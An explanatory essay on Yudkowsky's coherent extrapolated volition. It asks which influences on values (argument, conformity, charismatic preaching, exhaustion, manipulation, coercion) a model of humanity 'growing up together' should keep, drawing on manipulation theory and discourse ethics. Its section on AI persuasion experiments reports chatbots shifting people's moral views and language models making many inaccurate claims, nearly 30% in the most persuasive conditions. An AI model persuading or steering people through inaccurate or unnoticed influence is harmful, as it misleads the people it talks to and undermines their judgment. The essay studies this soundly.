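# Moral growth, manipulation and coercion in a joint extrapolation of humanity's values

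## The question: what "growing up together" should include

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for the goal that programmers should give an extremely powerful artificial intelligence. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a paper for the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better and had matured further in one another's company, and it would act on the wishes that agreed. It would not simply carry out people's present instructions or enforce a moral code written by its programmers.

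People who grow up together change one another's values by teaching, arguing and setting an example, but also by shaming, flattering, frightening and outlasting each other. A model of humanity growing up together has to include some of these influences. If it includes all of them, the AI may end up serving the values of whoever was best at influencing other people.

### From Fred's boxes to humanity's wish

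Yudkowsky starts with a simple example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Anyone who wants to help Fred imagines what he would choose if he were better informed. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for imagining this "the dynamic".

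When the question is about a diamond, the imagined Fred is almost the real one. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer who had never heard of computers, and we asked him what an AI should do with the world, he would need years of education before he could answer. He would have to face moral questions he cannot yet pose, and different possible Freds would finish those years with different answers. CEV involves answering this much harder question for everyone alive. Its target is what we would want if we had more knowledge and quicker minds, "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together".

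The case of Fred and the diamond illustrates "knowing more". "Thinking faster" applies to someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes for reaching a banana, who would see a simpler way after another week's thought. In the example for "being more the people we wished we were", Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that the real cause is hatred, although Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing. It then models a Fred with less hatred, who is horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

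CEV extrapolates humanity's values because programmers who wrote values down directly might get them wrong, and a fixed code would make the mistake permanent. Yudkowsky recalls how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and wonders which of today's ordinary practices will look like that later. In a later restatement of the proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he writes that the ancient Greeks would have told a superintelligence to aim for glorious deaths in battle. CEV itself could also be mistaken, so its first task includes asking what procedure humanity would prefer to it, and the AI may replace CEV with the answer.

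The word "coherent" in CEV also doesn't mean that people will agree. Yudkowsky explains, in a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong, that the AI should act only on the parts that cohere and leave options open elsewhere. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which counts CEV among its precursors, keeps the idealizing but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint.

### Nobody grows up in a padded cell

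The 2004 paper explains the clause about growing up together in three short paragraphs. It says the AI should not extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell". You will spend your life among other people, so a model that leaves them out would describe someone else. Yudkowsky adds that the model should include interaction so that it can capture the "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", where memes are ideas and habits that spread from person to person.

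These two reasons conflict over which influences to include. An accurate extrapolation would include every influence that people really exert on one another, even the vicious ones, whereas selecting for niceness means choosing the influences that make people kinder, and so judging them by their effects.

Infants show why it matters which influences are included. Parents want their six-month-old to become an adult human being, but the infant has no such wish. Yudkowsky fears that if the AI extrapolated each infant's volition in isolation, it might lead the infant away from ordinary human development, and nothing in the infant would resist. Most adults are glad of some influences they never asked for, so it would be a mistake to include only those to which people had consented beforehand. Yudkowsky once wanted a future society to rule out even the smallest nonconsensual effect of one person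 on another. He gave that up because it would remove so much of human nature, and not only the bad parts.

"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" addresses what should be left out in one sentence. It says that our CEV "may judge some memetic dynamics as not worth extrapolating", and gives the example of not searching out the most appealing trash-talk television show. Much later, it says in passing that social forces count "if we want them to be" counted. Neither remark contains a criterion. The television example shows that an influence can be powerful without deserving a place in the model, but it does not identify what is wrong with the show. The judge is also the extrapolated population itself, whose judgement is a product of the influences it is judging. Any appeal to people's own approval has to face this circularity.

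Yudkowsky's later writing argues for a criterion more than it specifies one. In the restatement, he writes that "Every improvement is a change, but not every change is an improvement", and asks for an abstract test of "valid directions of progress". He proposes more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-understanding and self-control. This list describes the extrapolation of one individual and no longer includes growing up together. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, the companion page on the ethical theory behind CEV, allows new arguments, "so long as the arguments weren't hacking my brain". It separates valid arguments from those "that merely change our minds", and mentions rotating spiral patterns that might overpower a human brain. A gifted preacher, or a friend who will not let the matter drop, is harder to judge than a spiral, and for such cases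 the page's only standard is that we ourselves would endorse the conditions.

Another, more basic complaint about the clause comes from the forum post *CEV*. People who idealize themselves tend to do so in different directions, and according to the post, the words about growing up together are an attempt to reconcile these diverging wishes that only obscures how hard it is. This is a little unfair to the 2004 paper, since Yudkowsky accepts "humanity wants nothing coherent" as a possible answer and forbids the AI to force agreement. But the complaint has some merit, because living together often does bring people into agreement, and some of the quickest ways of reaching it are ugly.

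### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and admits that they are ad hoc.

- **Spread** is how far the possible results scatter. You may predictably want a banana tomorrow, or you may have a 30% chance of wanting one, depending on things that nobody can compute.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You will not want the banana if you get it, and you will complain if you don't.
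- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree. At medium distance you would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

Coherence then means that many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are neither muddled nor spread on the point at issue, and meet no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

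Objections need less agreement than positive demands: "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Distance and spread should weaken a positive demand much faster than an objection. Before the paper was final, Yudkowsky worried that the rule might make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace, so he demoted it to an optional rule for a society living under CEV, one that the starting procedure might or might not contain.

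All of this concerns how firm a wish is, not how it came about. A joint extrapolation is a model in which people's values develop while they interact, and the people inside it are the modelled population. Suppose that in such a model one faction shouts down every dissenter for a generation, until everyone sincerely shares its view. Spread is small because the model ends in the same place on every run, and there is no muddle. The low bar for objections gives no protection, since nobody is left who objects. Distance might serve as a warning if people today would balk at the result, but moral growth would trigger the same warning. Yudkowsky expects that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from the interracial marriages of 2000.

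### Ana and the grain

Ana lives in a village that has stored grain. Famine has driven strangers to the edge of the fields, and the village must decide whether they have a claim on the grain. Ana at first thinks they have none, but some time later she thinks they do.

If Ana had changed her mind because a recount found twice as many sacks as anyone had supposed, her case would be like Fred's with his boxes. She would have learned a fact but would still care about the same things. A value change is a change in what someone cares about for its own sake, and Ana now cares whether the strangers eat, which she did not before. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude, defines values as deeper guiding principles that reach across situations and consistently shape how a person judges them. Ana's concern for the strangers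 fits this definition because it is not a passing preference and will outlast this harvest.

She might have changed her answer from no to yes in any of six ways, each of which could as easily have changed it from yes to no.

| Route | From no to yes | From yes to no |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | A neighbour reminds her that her own grandparents survived on another village's grain, and she can find no relevant difference. | A neighbour argues that the village holds the grain in trust for its children, who have no other store. |
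| Living among the strangers | After a month in their camp she knows the families by name. | During a month in their camp she sees them drive off people hungrier than they are. |
| Conformity | Nearly everyone she knows says yes, and in time she feels it too. | Nearly everyone she knows says no, and in time she feels it too. |
| A charismatic speaker | A preacher she adores calls the strangers kin. | A preacher she adores calls them a temptation to resist. |
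| Schooling | A year of lessons teaches her that food belongs to the hungry. | A year of lessons teaches her that food belongs to those who grew it. |
| Exhaustion | On the third night of the meeting she stops resisting, and a week later the view she gave in to is her own. | The same meeting wears her down in the other direction. |

Coercion, getting someone to comply by force or by a threat that leaves no reasonable alternative, is not among the six. If the headman threatens to expel Ana, she may vote as he likes without changing what she cares about. Threats can still change values slowly, when people who are afraid to disagree lose the habit of disagreeing. Manipulation is harder to classify. It is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that gives its target grounds for moral complaint, but theorists disagree about what those grounds are. The speaker, the school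 and the long meeting might each be manipulative or innocent, depending on details the table leaves out.

The two columns are there to catch the mistake of judging an influence by the value it produces. Most readers will probably want the village to share, so they may call Ana's change moral learning when she ends at yes and manipulation when she ends at no, and believe they are judging how she got there. In the sense that matters for a joint extrapolation, an influence is legitimate if its effect on people's values should be kept because of how the influence works, whatever value comes out. Just as a fair trial can convict an innocent man, a legitimate influence can lead Ana to a bad view, and bullying can lead her to a good one.

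Sharma and colleagues build the same symmetry into an example of their own. Someone weighing a development that would clear a forest discusses it with an AI assistant and is pressured, without noticing, to put human economic needs above the environment, "or vice versa". They count the resulting judgement as inauthentic in both cases. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) provides experimental evidence that persuasion can be aimed in a chosen direction. Short conversations with a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral views, and the shifts persisted. One condition was designed to make participants stricter and another to make them more lenient, alongside a control group. The experiment falls somewhat short of Ana's case, because ratings of how immoral an act is, or how much punishment it deserves, are narrower than guiding principles.

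Yudkowsky rules out letting the AI's designers keep whichever influences lead to good values, regardless of how those influences work. He says that anyone who tampers with CEV to make sure it comes out "right" may as well abandon it, since the point was to avoid relying on the programmers' idea of right. The alignment paper *Position* (2026) describes CEV as "volitional all the way down", meaning that its standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. With no separate standard for judging the result, we have to judge the process. Yet Yudkowsky's own case for modelling society appealed to niceness, which is a result, and the paper never reconciles this with his objection to tampering.

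There are four views of what makes a process legitimate. The first is that an influence is legitimate when it works by engaging a person's ability to recognize and weigh reasons. The second is that changes are legitimate when they come out of discussion among free and equal people. The third is that the person who changes must steer the change or endorse it. The fourth is that influences are legitimate when they reliably lead people to moral truth.

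The four views differ on Ana's month in the camp. Nobody there offers her an argument or holds a fair discussion, and she may have gone only because her mother sent her, but it could still be the surest way for her to find out what the strangers are owed. All four views agree on the trash-talk show, Yudkowsky's one example of an influence to leave out. It gives viewers no reasons and no chance to answer back, most would not choose to be shaped by it, and it is a poor guide to right and wrong.

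## The view that legitimate influence works through reasons

On the first of the four views, an influence on someone's values belongs in the extrapolation if it gives her reasons and lets her respond to them, but not if it tricks her, pressures her or bypasses her judgment. A reason here is anything that counts in favour of caring about something, and people can encounter one without hearing an argument. If Ana sees how thin the strangers' children are, she has encountered a reason to share the grain, even if nobody states it.

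The view suits CEV because the AI already has to imagine people who know more and think faster, and both are improvements in how people handle reasons. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes the rational capacities as abilities to test beliefs by logic, judge options by one's own beliefs and values, revise these in light of new information, and act on the result. An influence that works through these abilities extends the improvement the AI began by correcting Ana's facts. The view also seems to let us treat both columns of her table alike, since we can apparently tell whether a neighbour gave her a reason without first deciding whether the village should share.

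The view also has a moral argument behind it. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026) cites Thomas Hill's reading of Kant, on which respecting people means trying to reason with them. It also quotes Claudia Mills, for whom a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers" and doesn't mind whether they are good ones. If someone changed Ana's values this way, her new values would be more his doing than hers.

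### Threats and manipulation

Joseph Raz, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, held that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation doesn't but perverts the way she chooses among them. On Michael Kligman and Charles Culver's account, coercion involves incentives so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

Coercion is slightly awkward for the reasons view because a threat does give its target a reason. If the headman will expel Ana unless she votes no, she has a good reason to vote no, and her judgment may be sound when she gives in. But the threat gives her no reason to think that the strangers have no claim on the grain. To exclude threats, and bribes too, a defender of the view has to count only reasons that bear on the value itself, not reasons to act as if one held it.

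Many cases lie between persuading and forcing. In an example from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward and hard, though not overwhelmingly so. Faden and her co-authors call this manipulation, and most of the philosophical work since then has been about what such cases have in common with lies, guilt trips and flattery.

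### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

The first family of theories defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. The clearest example would be subliminal advertising, if it worked as well as people imagine, because a message too brief to notice would make you buy a drink without engaging your judgment. Very little real manipulation is like this, so Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it more broadly as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition covers a surgeon who gets a patient to agree to an operation by quoting a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. But it leaves out a teenager who nags for a new phone, or adolescents who press a friend to smoke, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the target in both cases knows what is going on.

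Widening the definition again to count every nonrational influence as manipulation would cover nagging, but also much ordinary moral persuasion. Someone who appeals to the Golden Rule asks you to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, often without adding any new fact. If a neighbour asks Ana to picture herself hungry at the edge of someone else's field, it would be strange to accuse him of manipulating her. A defender of the reasons view should probably reply that suitable emotions are themselves responses to reasons. But then we need to know which emotions are suitable, and that is close to the question we started with.

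Theories in the second family treat manipulation as trickery. The model is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unwarranted suspicion and a murderous rage. In a 1996 paper, Noggle argued that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of them. On this account, a guilt trip is trickery because it produces more guilt than the situation deserves. Manipulation that misleads nobody is a problem for these theories. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk imagines a terrible cook, Mark, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. She may believe him, be right to believe him, and be appropriately worried.

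It also matters whose ideals we use. Noggle's 1996 definition uses the influencer's own, which *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* credits with avoiding debates about autonomy, freedom and practical rationality. In a joint extrapolation, however, this definition would not count a sincere fanatic as manipulative when he tries to make everyone share his errors, because by his own standards he is improving them. If we use the correct ideals instead, he does count as manipulative, but then the AI has to know how much guilt or fear a situation really deserves. Yudkowsky proposed CEV so that nobody would have to specify that kind of knowledge in advance.

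The third family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure. It easily explains the cases of Carola, the nagging teenager and the intimidated patient, but it doesn't cover Iago, who doesn't pressure Othello. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate, and some have defined manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition covers the cases, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for two such different things.

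### Sound arguments can manipulate too

All three families assume that honest argument is safe. Gorin describes a case that counts against this. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares by earning your trust with sensible advice, sound arguments and many true statements that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. If you later read his journal, you would reasonably conclude that he was manipulating you all along, although he gave you only good reasons.

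Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes a more common case. Someone arguing with Bob about abortion sincerely believes her position and supports it with true premises. She also knows facts about fetal development that Bob would count against it, but she withholds them because she thinks he would be wrong to do so. Bob has no compelling reason to expect this from her, though he would if she were a lawyer in court or a salesperson. Breakey argues that she wrongs Bob, and that her method fails a "sunlight test" because it works only while he doesn't know about it.

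For a joint extrapolation, the two cases come apart. A theory of manipulation is mainly about what the manipulator did wrong, whereas the extrapolation needs to know whether to keep the change in the person he influenced. Gorin's schemer behaves badly, but the advice was good and you accepted it because it was good, so there is little reason to undo what you learned from it. Bob's new view rests on a selection that somebody else made for him. In principle the AI can repair this by showing him the missing facts, as the clause about knowing more requires, and seeing whether his view survives. (It is harder to repair the influence of someone who controls the agenda and so chooses which questions come up at all.)

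### Mistakes, captured agency and people as machines

Two books from 2025 and a series of papers have tried to improve on the three families. Noggle's Mistake Account, in *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, treats both trickery and pressure as ways of getting someone to make a mistake. In trickery the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state, while in pressure it is akrasia, or weakness of will, in which you act against your own better judgment. For example, a parent who buys the phone on the ninth request still thinks it is a bad idea, but buys it to end the nagging.

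This account depends on whether pressure works through weakness of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves that open and refers readers to criticism by the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. Carola is a hard case for the account because she may calmly judge that a bad lunch is better than the risk that Mark will injure himself, and then eating the lunch is what she thinks best. Noggle could reply that Mark has coerced her, if his threat left her no reasonable alternative. But if Mark threatened only a week of sulking, she might still make the same calculation without any failure of will. The account also has a gap when applied to values rather than actions, since weakness of will explains why someone votes against her own view but not how she later comes to hold the view she voted for.

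Massimo Renzo gives a different account of the damage in a 2025 paper that the encyclopedia discusses at length. He argues that manipulators need our ability to respond to reasons, so they don't disable it. They interfere with our efforts to respond well, so that we either fail to do what we have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Our agency then serves the manipulator's ends and works against itself. Renzo applies this to manipulation for our own good too, since the manipulator still imposes an end on us instead of letting us choose whether and how to pursue it.

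The phrase "for the wrong reason" makes Renzo's account unusually useful for CEV. Suppose Ana ought to share the grain, and a preacher gets her to do so by making her want his approval. She ends up on the right side, but the strangers' hunger played no part in her decision, and she would presumably switch sides if the preacher did. If we judged only by the outcome, we would miss what was wrong. The encyclopedia's main objection is that Renzo's account is difficult to apply until he says whether "reasons" means what is objectively worth doing, what makes sense given the person's present beliefs, what is in her interest or what morality requires. If he means what is objectively worth doing, the AI again needs to know in advance what that is.

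In *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025), Cohen rejects the search for a definition of manipulation. Cohen thinks that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it through the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. The metaphor fits better when the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits her vulnerabilities, conceals what he is doing, affects her in ways she doesn't want, or behaves differently from what the situation would lead us to expect. None of these features is necessary, and most come in degrees, so there is no line where manipulation begins.

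Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025), he rejects the charge that treating people as machines must be disrespectful. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, written for a debate with Noggle, he argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case of manipulation. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where rational persuasion would fail or backfire. For example, telling a shy guest that he has no grounds for feeling insecure would make things worse, so you might use some harmless nonrational means to calm him instead.

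Noggle thinks that this stretches the word beyond its ordinary use, which usually implies criticism, and that we would still have to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong. The debate is continuing, and De Marco and Davies, in *Manipulation*, announced four articles by Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments from four other authors in March 2027. But if Cohen is right about the facts, a joint extrapolation faces a problem even if he is wrong about the word. An AI that removed everything machine-like from people's dealings with each other would then be modelling people who are colder and clumsier than we are.

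### Courtship and other welcome influences

Sarah Buss made a related argument in 2005 that challenges a central part of the reasons view. She disputes the common claim that manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life. A manipulator, she argues, usually relies on his target to make her own choice, so he doesn't take that choice away. She adds that an autonomous person wouldn't rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign and some is valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and perhaps have to cultivate, by means we could fairly call manipulative.

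The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. The first is that autonomy requires more than making a choice. If false beliefs prevent you from achieving the ends you chose, you govern your life less well than you might. This reply is convincing for deception but doesn't apply to charm. The second is that manipulation an autonomous person would agree to, for instance in courtship, isn't wrongful.

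That may be true, but it changes the subject from reasons to consent. Someone who falls in love acquires a new and very important value, and few people would want the AI to discard it because candlelight helped bring it about. If the AI should keep it because the lovers would have agreed to be courted, or are glad of it now, then their approval makes the influence legitimate. A defender of the reasons view could answer that candlelight merely brought two people together, and that each then found something in the other worth loving. This is probably right for many couples, but for others it sounds like an explanation they came up with afterwards.

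Buss's and Cohen's arguments are mostly about whether it is acceptable to influence people in these ways. But an acceptable influence can still be a poor basis for deciding how an AI should treat the world. Nobody wrongs Ana by being charming at dinner, but if the charm is all that changed her mind about the grain, the strangers could fairly complain that her new opinion had nothing to do with them.

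### Influences that nobody intended

A modelled population would contain influences that nobody intended. Fashions spread, moods worsen, and a rumour can frighten a village even if everyone who passed it on was sincere. On Renzo's account, manipulators act intentionally, so nobody has manipulated the frightened villagers.

Some philosophers think manipulation doesn't require a clear intention to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty without consciously wanting to.

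Klenk goes further and replaces intention with negligence. On this account, manipulators choose their method because it works, for instance, rather than because it might reveal reasons to the other person. This covers Mark's threat and a politician who gives excellent arguments for protecting the environment only to win votes. It can also cover software, such as an algorithm that tries out many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells the most. Nobody needs to have planned the tricks it settles on, and it keeps them regardless of whether they reveal any reasons to the customer.

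But even negligence is a fact about the influencer, and Klenk (2022) admits in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that it reveals next to nothing about the person influenced. He therefore gives a separate account of the victim, in which behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. On this account, Othello would be just as much a victim if Iago were a robot. If a bad dream had convinced Othello that Desdemona was unfaithful, Klenk would call the result tragic, but wouldn't say that Othello had been manipulated.

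Klenk seems right about the word "manipulation", and the dream case shows why a joint extrapolation can't stop at excluding manipulation. Othello's jealousy shouldn't guide an AI whether it came from Iago or from a dream, and the same goes for the frightened village. So the reasons view is strongest when it drops both intention and injustice, and its only test is whether people changed because they noticed something that bears on the question. This filter is much stricter than a ban on manipulation, and it requires a way to tell when noticing caused the change.

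### Would it have worked whatever its content?

One tempting test is to keep the influence the same and change the message. If the preacher could have made Ana either love or fear the strangers just by telling her to, then his hold over her changed her mind, and nothing about the strangers did. A pill that made people believe whatever they read next would also fail the test. An argument is supposed to pass because it should stop working when its premises are replaced with irrelevant ones.

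The problem with this view is that many good influences don't work through reasons. Most people who love their hometown would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and the same is true of families and native languages. In each case, the attachment forms largely regardless of what its object is like. Yet hardly anyone thinks their affection for their own sister is a kind of brainwashing. A defender of the reasons view can say that a shared history creates new reasons, so you have grounds to care for your sister that a stranger doesn't have. This reply helps explain affection for a sister, but it is less clear that growing up near a particular river gives anyone a reason to treasure it.

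Some of the worst influences, meanwhile, pass this test. Suppose a story spreads through the village that the strangers caused the famine by offending heaven, and that anyone who pities them is already under their spell. The story relieves the villagers of guilt and gives them a reason to ignore objections. A story about crop rotation would have no such effect, so the original plainly works through its content. But the test can't distinguish content that appeals to people because it shows them something from content that flatters or frightens them. To tell these apart, we have to look at the quality of the reasons again.

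### What the AI persuasion experiments found

Experiments on persuasive AI are a good check on how far the content of arguments moves people. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models, across 707 issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. They then used a language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to judge the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

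The most persuasive strategy was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Each extra factual claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

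So far, this is encouraging for the reasons view, since something that at least looked like evidence persuaded people better than psychological technique did. But the models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. In the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

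The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on the falsehoods. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make things up, which produced more inaccurate claims but no more persuasion. Models that try to cite a great many facts seem to run out of true ones. This clears the models of one kind of trickery, but it reflects badly on the listeners, who apparently responded to the number of claims and paid little attention to whether they were true.

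Later experiments gave similar results. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI was more persuasive by 4.6 points, and the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points after coaching. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People whose partner had made a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had lied.

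Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet say why the number of claims matters. More claims may give people more grounds, or a better chance of hearing the one argument they find convincing, and a defender of the reasons view could accept either explanation. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it, in which case the influence would fail the content test even though it came through an argument. The effects also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the study measured opinions on policy, which can change while someone's values stay the same.

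The people in CEV would know more than these participants, so false claims should be less of a problem for them. Thinking faster might also help them weigh 37 claims instead of counting them. But their persuaders would think faster too, and could produce thousands of claims. So an AI applying the reasons view can't treat an influence as legitimate just because it has the form of an argument. It has to check that the people in the model could follow the argument and did.

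### Ana's routes

Ana's change through argument is the easiest to accept. Her neighbour's point about her grandparents bears directly on the question, and so does the opposing point about the children's only store, provided that neither neighbour is holding back something she would want to know. The change from her month in the camp is mostly acceptable too. She sees what hunger is like, or she sees the strangers drive off people hungrier than themselves, and both are relevant to what the village owes them. But part of the month's effect is familiarity, and she might have warmed to almost anyone. On this view, the AI should keep what she noticed and discount the warmth, if it can separate them.

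Conformity mostly doesn't count as legitimate influence on this view. Nearly everyone's agreement could be a reason if her neighbours had each thought about it separately, as it would be if they had each counted the sacks. But in the table's example, she simply comes to feel what they feel. The preacher has shown her something if calling the strangers "kin" would still move her when she heard it from someone she didn't adore. Being worn down on the third night of a meeting is the clearest failure, since she stops resisting without having learned anything new about the strangers or the grain.

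Schooling is the hardest case for the view. A year of lessons passes if it gives Ana reasons and lets her argue with them. But she could follow those lessons only because, long before she could weigh reasons, adults had taught her to notice and care when other people were hungry. If the AI removes every influence that didn't work through reasons, it has to remove that early teaching too, and the infants Yudkowsky worried about would never develop a judgment to respect.

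## The view that legitimate change comes from free and equal discussion

The second view holds that a change in a group's values has authority when it could result from a discussion among free and equal people in which only the better argument counts. Unlike the reasons view, it doesn't require the AI to know in advance which reasons are good, because the people in the model find that out by discussing them.

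The view also explains why an extrapolation should have people grow up together. Ana can try to imagine how the grain looks to the strangers, but she may get it wrong, and a stranger who is there can tell her so. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who did most to develop the view, makes this point against Kant in *Communicative Ethics* (1998). Kant thought that each of us could test a moral rule alone by imagining ourselves in everyone else's place. Habermas replies that this works only where people's lives and interests are much alike. Where they differ, he says, people have to test the rule together, each from her own understanding of herself and the world.

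### The conditions

Habermas's basic principle is that a norm, or rule about how people ought to act, is valid only if everyone it concerns could accept it in a practical discourse. A discourse is a discussion in which people try to convince each other by giving reasons, so bargaining doesn't count. A second principle specifies that they must be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm.

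He names four features that such a discussion needs:

- It excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
- It gives all participants an equal opportunity to contribute.
- The participants mean what they say.
- It is free of external and internal coercion, so that only the better reasons lead people to say yes or no.

People usually call a discussion like this the "ideal speech situation". In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund points out that the phrase comes from Habermas's account of descriptive truth, and that Habermas's ideal for practical questions isn't quite the same.

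The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out more detailed rules that Habermas borrowed from the philosopher Robert Alexy. Everyone who can speak and act may take part. Anyone may question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may prevent people from using these rights. The right to express needs matters in Ana's village because a stranger with no theory of property can still tell the meeting that her children haven't eaten.

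Habermas thinks that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted rules like these. He identifies them by checking whether denying the rule clashes with the act of asserting something, as in the sentence "It is raining but I don't believe it." He also denies that the rules presuppose the morality they are supposed to test, since they govern only how people argue and not how they treat each other elsewhere. If he were right, programmers could set up the discussion without imposing their own moral code, but his argument probably doesn't show that. According to the encyclopedia, almost none of Habermas's followers or critics think that his second principle follows logically from the rules, and he gradually added stronger premises. Amy Allen objects that some of these come from a theory of modernization that treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life. So anyone who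 builds equal speaking rights into a model should expect to defend them on moral grounds.

The best-known version for democratic politics is in Joshua Cohen's *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989). (Shlomo Cohen, who writes about manipulation, is a different person.) Joshua Cohen holds that a decision is legitimate exactly when free and equal people could have agreed to it by reasoning together, and he sets four conditions for the ideal discussion.

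| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Free | Only the results of the discussion, and the conditions that make it possible, bind the participants. No earlier authority does. |
| Reasoned | People must give reasons for and against proposals, and those reasons settle what happens to the proposals. |
| Equal | Everyone can put items on the agenda, propose, criticize and have an equal voice in the decision. Existing wealth and power don't affect anyone's chance to contribute. |
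| Aimed at consensus | People look for reasons that would persuade everyone who is committed to deciding in this way. |

The first condition is demanding. If a villager argues that the elders have always decided who gets grain, the others may ask why the elders' decision was a good one, and he needs an answer. The fourth condition is an aim, not a requirement that people reach agreement. Cohen accepts that even an ideal discussion can end in disagreement, in which case the participants vote.

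Both versions can seem to ask people to set aside their own interests. Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors, including Estlund, revised the ideal in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010). They argue that self-interest, suitably constrained, belongs in the discussion, because a group can hardly work out what is good for everyone without hearing what is good for each member. They still exclude coercive power, so nobody may use force or threaten sanctions. They also count some negotiation as deliberation. A villager may say that he is afraid for his own winter store, and the strangers may offer to work at the next harvest in return for grain, but the villager may not threaten to burn the barn if the decision goes against him.

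This revision makes the ideal more realistic but complicates CEV. If the villagers trade grain for labour, they have agreed on what to do, but they may care no more about the strangers than they did before. An AI looking for changes in people's values has to distinguish them from such bargains.

### Running the discussion in a model

An AI that used these conditions as a filter on a modelled population would first settle who takes part. In all six of Ana's routes, the villagers decide about the strangers at a meeting where the strangers have no part. Under these conditions, the strangers would take part with the same right to speak as the headman. Infants and people not yet born can't speak for themselves, so others have to represent them.

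The AI would then model the discussion with the unlimited time and full information that no real village assembly can have. Everyone in the model would know how many sacks there are and how long the famine will probably last, and nobody would have to go home before hearing the other side. These conditions are easy to stipulate, at least in theory.

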